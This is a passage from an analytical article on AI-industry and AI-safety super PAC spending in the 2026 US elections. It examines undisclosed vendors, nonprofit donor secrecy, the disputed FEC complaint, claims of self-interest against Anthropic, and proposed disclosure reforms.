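The timetable also looks ambitious. Democrats want to do something about AI but don't agree on what. At the *Newsweek* webinar, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One wanted product liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate systems before release. Persily thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not existential risk, and pointed to incident reports and testing before release as further safeguards. Mamo, who works with Democratic candidates, admitted that he didn't think there was a robust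 set of policy answers on jobs yet. He also warned against treating the local votes as a mandate to stop building data centers everywhere, noting that "there are parts of the country that are looking for economic development."

A month later, forecasts were more restrained. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published by Lawfare on December 7, saw a possible federal standard and tougher oversight, but expected the patchwork of state laws to survive. Investors had already reacted to the election with a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after it. States may well act before Congress. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Hashim, warned of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity.

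### How much of this the money would explain

If Congress does pass a strong AI law, the main cause will be the size of the Democratic majority, which AI groups did little to create. With 261 seats, Democrats would have 43 more than they need to control the House, so no race the AI networks entered would decide whether a bill could pass there.

Senate seats matter more, because each seat Democrats hold reduces the number of Republicans they have to persuade. If Leading the Future's money had kept South Carolina Republican, Democrats would have had to persuade five Republicans instead of the four in Hashim's calculation. Safety groups advertised on the winning side in Ohio and Kansas, but they could claim to have lowered that number only if their ads decided the races. That is unlikely in Ohio, where the ads were a small share of the spending.

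Safety money could matter more in finding the last few Republican votes. Public First supported Senator Pete Ricketts, who won, and its nonprofit ran ads praising Senator Josh Hawley for backing guardrails. Hashim thinks a bill needs four friendly senators, so these two would be half. But Ricketts and Hawley had their own reasons for worrying about AI, and the crypto industry supported Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego without winning their votes. A Republican asked to defy Trump on AI would face at least as much party pressure as they did, and would receive much less money.

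## Hidden donors and the charge that safety money is industry money

Neither side fully disclosed who was behind its AI ads in 2026. Leading the Future's super PACs named nearly all of their donors but almost none of the firms that did their work. Public First's super PACs named a nonprofit as their main donor, and that nonprofit did not disclose its own donors.

Voters might have used the information. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew had an AI super PAC's support, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and the result suited its strategy. But voters would presumably also hold Public First's support against a candidate.

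### The Delaware companies

On October 30, 2025, someone registered two companies in Delaware, Lantern Production Consultants LLC and Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, then paid nearly all of its bills through Lantern. American Mission, the Republican arm, used Summit Ridge.

The watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint about this with the FEC on May 5. By its count, Lantern had received $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending, and Summit Ridge had received $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent of American Mission's. Both companies used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. The group found only one other client for Summit Ridge, American Mission Florida, which Leading the Future also funds. Yet American Mission reported buying television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services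 and banking fees from Summit Ridge.

The sums had more than tripled by late October. The Intercept put them at $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny. The total of $38.7 million is about half of what the network's three main super PACs had received.

The missing names are those of the firms that made the ads, placed them and gave advice. A consulting firm might work for a House candidate in the spring and then make a super PAC's ads for the same candidate in the summer. If the firm shares the campaign's plans with the super PAC, the ads could become illegal contributions. A reporter could notice the overlap if the firm's name appeared in both sets of filings, but not if the super PAC's filings named only "Lantern". The complaint alleges misreporting, not coordination, but checking for coordination would require those names.

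Political groups can also have more ordinary reasons to hide a vendor. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that firms may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation. It also notes that politicians press consultants to work for only one party, which would be awkward for a firm helping a network that bought ads for both. The alleged practice is not limited to AI money, since the center filed similar complaints against a congressional candidate in Texas and Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries.

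### The legal dispute

A super PAC that hires an advertising agency normally reports the agency and does not have to list the camera crew. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Sues FEC Over Dismissal of Complaint Alleging Violations by Trump Campaign* explains that the committee must name the final recipients if the middleman is not at arm's length from the committee or merely passes the money along.

The dispute is about whether Lantern and Summit Ridge were real businesses. The circumstantial evidence against them is fairly strong, because a new company with no public presence is unlikely to have had the staff for so many kinds of work. But political consultants could set up a company for one large client and do real work through it. The FEC could find out by demanding invoices and bank records.

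The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they followed campaign finance law, according to the abstract of *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). Leading the Future also told *WIRED* that its tactics were legal. The network could answer the charge better by publishing a list of the vendors than by denying it, though it would say it has no duty to do so.

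The FEC's past decisions should give the network some confidence. In *MUR #7774*, FEC commissioners voted 4 to 2 to dismiss a complaint that a House campaign had misreported whom it was paying. They also dismissed the Campaign Legal Center's complaint that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign had passed money through two businesses, and the center sued in response.

For now, the FEC cannot rule on the complaint. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement, but it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and has had only two, both Democrats, for more than a year. The Senate was expected to vote on the evening of December 7 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, whose confirmation would bring the number to four, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

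Even then, enforcement takes four votes, so all four commissioners would have to agree. They would also inherit more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The AI complaint is further from that limit, since American Mission's first ads date from December 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rules stay in force without a quorum and that the FEC can enforce them once it regains one. But any finding will come too late to inform voters in 2026.

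### What the nonprofits can keep private

As a 501(c)(4), Public First Action does not have to publicly disclose who gave it the $24.3 million it passed to super PACs, when they gave it, or what conditions they set. It also does not have to publish its bank balance during the year or most of its spending on issue ads. Its tax return will show yearly totals, but if it uses the calendar year, it can file as late as November 2027. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic chose to announce them.

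When donors are named, outsiders can check what a network says about its funding. Leading the Future said that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave to its Republican arm, American Mission. Campaign Legal Center found support for this in American Mission's filings, which list $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, apparently his company. Brad Carson of Public First says his group has received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but outsiders can check only the gifts that went directly to its super PACs.

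Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which can likewise keep its donors private. In May, *WIRED* reported that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the network, described the posts as undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram. Think Big has to put its name on its attack ads, but a viewer of an undisclosed influencer post would not know it was advertising, and the FEC would have no record of the post if it mentioned no candidate.

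### Whether Anthropic's gifts freed money for elections

Public First Action is not allowed to spend Anthropic's $40 million on elections. That money freed other donors' money for elections only if it paid for work the nonprofit would have done anyway.

Public First Action sent its super PACs $5.5 million in the week beginning February 17, five days after Anthropic announced its first gift. The timing suggests that Anthropic's gift may have funded the transfers, but the primaries in early March explain it equally well.

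In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project for conservatives, a few days before Anthropic announced its second gift to the nonprofit. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the project aimed to build Republican support for AI safeguards, which Anthropic's condition would allow. If the nonprofit had already set aside other donors' money for the project, it could have paid for it with Anthropic's money instead and sent the other donors' money to super PACs. But Public First's super PACs spent only about $5.6 million on federal candidates after early July, so the second gift can't have freed much more than that for their ads.

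The nonprofit's budgets from before each gift would be the best evidence of whether the gift freed up other money. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $15 million on public education, received $20 million for that purpose and still spent only $15 million, the gift would have freed the $15 million already budgeted. It would have freed nothing if education spending had risen by the full $20 million. Dated records of the nonprofit's unrestricted funds would also show whether it could have afforded each transfer without Anthropic's money. An outside auditor could check these records and publish the findings without naming any donors.

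### The charge of self-interest

Campaign Legal Center makes the broadest version of the charge. Its September study counts Anthropic among the AI donors who gave more than $180 million to gain influence, and compares them to oil and drug companies. On this view, Anthropic's support for more regulation hardly matters, because a company with a huge stake in the rules is still using its wealth to shape them, and the public can't match that spending.

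The center's $180 million total may count $50 million twice, in which case the correct figure is closer to $130 million. The center's May complaint made this error when it put the money behind Leading the Future at more than $125 million. It counted both $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, but these are the same $50 million, which FEC reports list twice. Koltai gives the same $125 million. Without the duplicate, the donors gave $75.1 million, which matches Duong's count.

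The center also describes the giving as "an open effort to elect candidates." That fits the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to a super PAC, but it fits the company's own gifts poorly unless they freed other money for elections.

Other critics argue that regulation would help Anthropic against its competitors. Rogelberg writes that a patchwork of state rules favors Anthropic and Public First. The usual economic argument is that a large company can support a rule that imposes fixed costs because those costs take a larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion. Anthropic also wants export controls on AI chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

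New York's RAISE Act is weak evidence for this theory. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they affect Anthropic but not startups. Even Leading the Future came to support the final version. The theory fits better with Anthropic's July requests, which included government power to slow or block dangerous models. A company known for caution might expect to get through such a review faster than its rivals, but it might also be the first company the government stops.

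Anthropic supported AI regulation before it put money into campaigns. In 2024 it gave tentative support to an amended version of Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, which California's governor vetoed, and it later endorsed other AI legislation in the state. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to this lobbying. This history makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its position for the election, though the company could hold the view sincerely and still profit from it.

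### The attacks from the left and from Trump's allies

The Nation (2026) accused both AI camps of opposing candidates who promised to take on the industry. Its main example was North Carolina's 4th district, where Public First's Democratic arm spent more than $1.6 million in the last week of the primary to help Valerie Foushee, the incumbent, against Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner. Foushee sat on the commission that House Democrats created to draft an AI framework.

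This case is more troubling than New York, where Public First was defending the sponsor of a safety law. Foushee won narrowly, and the network gained the goodwill of someone helping to write her party's AI policy. It may simply have thought an incumbent in that position would be more useful to its cause than a newcomer. Public First Action had sent candidates a questionnaire about AI. If Foushee and Allam both replied, publishing their answers would help show whether it based its choice on policy.

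Trump's allies make almost the opposite accusation. They attack donors connected to effective altruism for spreading fear of AI "doom," which treats them as zealots rather than profiteers. Transformer found that many of Public First's named donors do come from those circles, but voters can't judge from that whether the rules these donors want are sensible. Both accusations can be true of the same person, since an Anthropic employee who sincerely fears a catastrophe may also own shares that regulation would make more valuable.

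### The replies, and what records can test

Anthropic replies that large sums were already going toward opposing AI safeguards and few organized groups were defending them. Leading the Future launched first, which supports part of this claim.

The charge is harder to make against some other donors. Michael Cohen, who gave Public First $500,000, is a university researcher. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave $200,000 to help Alex Bores in New York, works for OpenAI and seems to have little financial reason to help Anthropic. Chris Larsen, who spent much more on Bores, is a weaker counterexample because he is reportedly an Anthropic investor.

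Guardrails Alliance has received money from a teachers' union and a professors' union. Unions have their own interests in how AI affects jobs, but those interests differ from an AI company's. The share of the group's money that came from small donors is unknown.

| Claim | What public records can show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's people funded Public First's election ads | Named staff gave 11 percent of the super PACs' money; most of the rest came through the nonprofit |
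| Anthropic's corporate gifts freed money for elections | Nothing conclusive without the nonprofit's budgets and accounts |
| Many safety donors have no stake in Anthropic | Employers of named donors, but not what shares they own |
| Guardrails Alliance is independent of AI companies | The super PAC's donors, but not those of its 501(c)(4) |
| Regulation favors Anthropic over its rivals | Nothing in campaign finance filings; companies' costs under the new state laws would be better evidence |

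These records don't fully support *The Nation*'s description of the network's Democratic arm as "Anthropic's super PAC." They also don't show that most of the network's donors have no stake in Anthropic.

### What reformers would change

The easiest remedy needs no new law. If the FEC regained its quorum and accepted Campaign Legal Center's reading of the payee rule, Think Big and American Mission would have to name the firms behind $38.7 million of payments, but voters would learn nothing new about donors. The network could also publish the firms' names voluntarily, and Public First Action could name its donors with their consent.

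Campaign Legal Center also wants stronger transparency rules that make it easier to "follow the money." The best-known proposal of this kind is the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010. It would require nonprofits that spend on elections, including through gifts to super PACs, to name their large donors. The act would have filled the biggest disclosure gap on the safety side by identifying people behind the $24.3 million.

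It might not have covered Anthropic, though. Recent versions exempt a donor who forbids in writing any campaign use of the gift, if the nonprofit agrees and keeps the money in a separate account. A company less willing to announce its gifts could use the same exemption to stay anonymous. Build American AI's influencer posts probably wouldn't be covered either, if they did not mention candidates.

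Faster reporting would help with money disclosed only after people have voted. Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* criticizes groups that form shortly before an election and time their activity to keep voters uninformed. The Intercept's *We Tracked the Front Groups Fueling the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that a group with no record in Michigan bought $5 million of television ads for Haley Stevens in the state's Democratic Senate primary while its backers were still unknown.

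The AI networks mostly used affiliates with known backers, but Building the Future came close to this model. It spent $2.51 million on South Carolina's Senate race and reported no donors before the election. Candidates' campaigns already have to report large late gifts within 48 hours. If super PACs had been required to do the same all year, South Carolinians could have seen who was paying for a data center group's ads in a race where data centers were a central issue. New Yorkers would have known about Amodei's May 4 gift, which Politico reported on July 16, well before the June 23 primary.

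The center also wants stricter rules to keep outside spending independent of campaigns. These rules would reveal little by themselves, but investigators could enforce them more easily if super PACs had to name their vendors.

Its most ambitious goal is to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, which would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal. That would limit the money without revealing its source. Four people could no longer supply almost all of a $75 million fund, and capped gifts to candidates would matter more. Anthropic's employees had already made 302 such gifts by the end of March.
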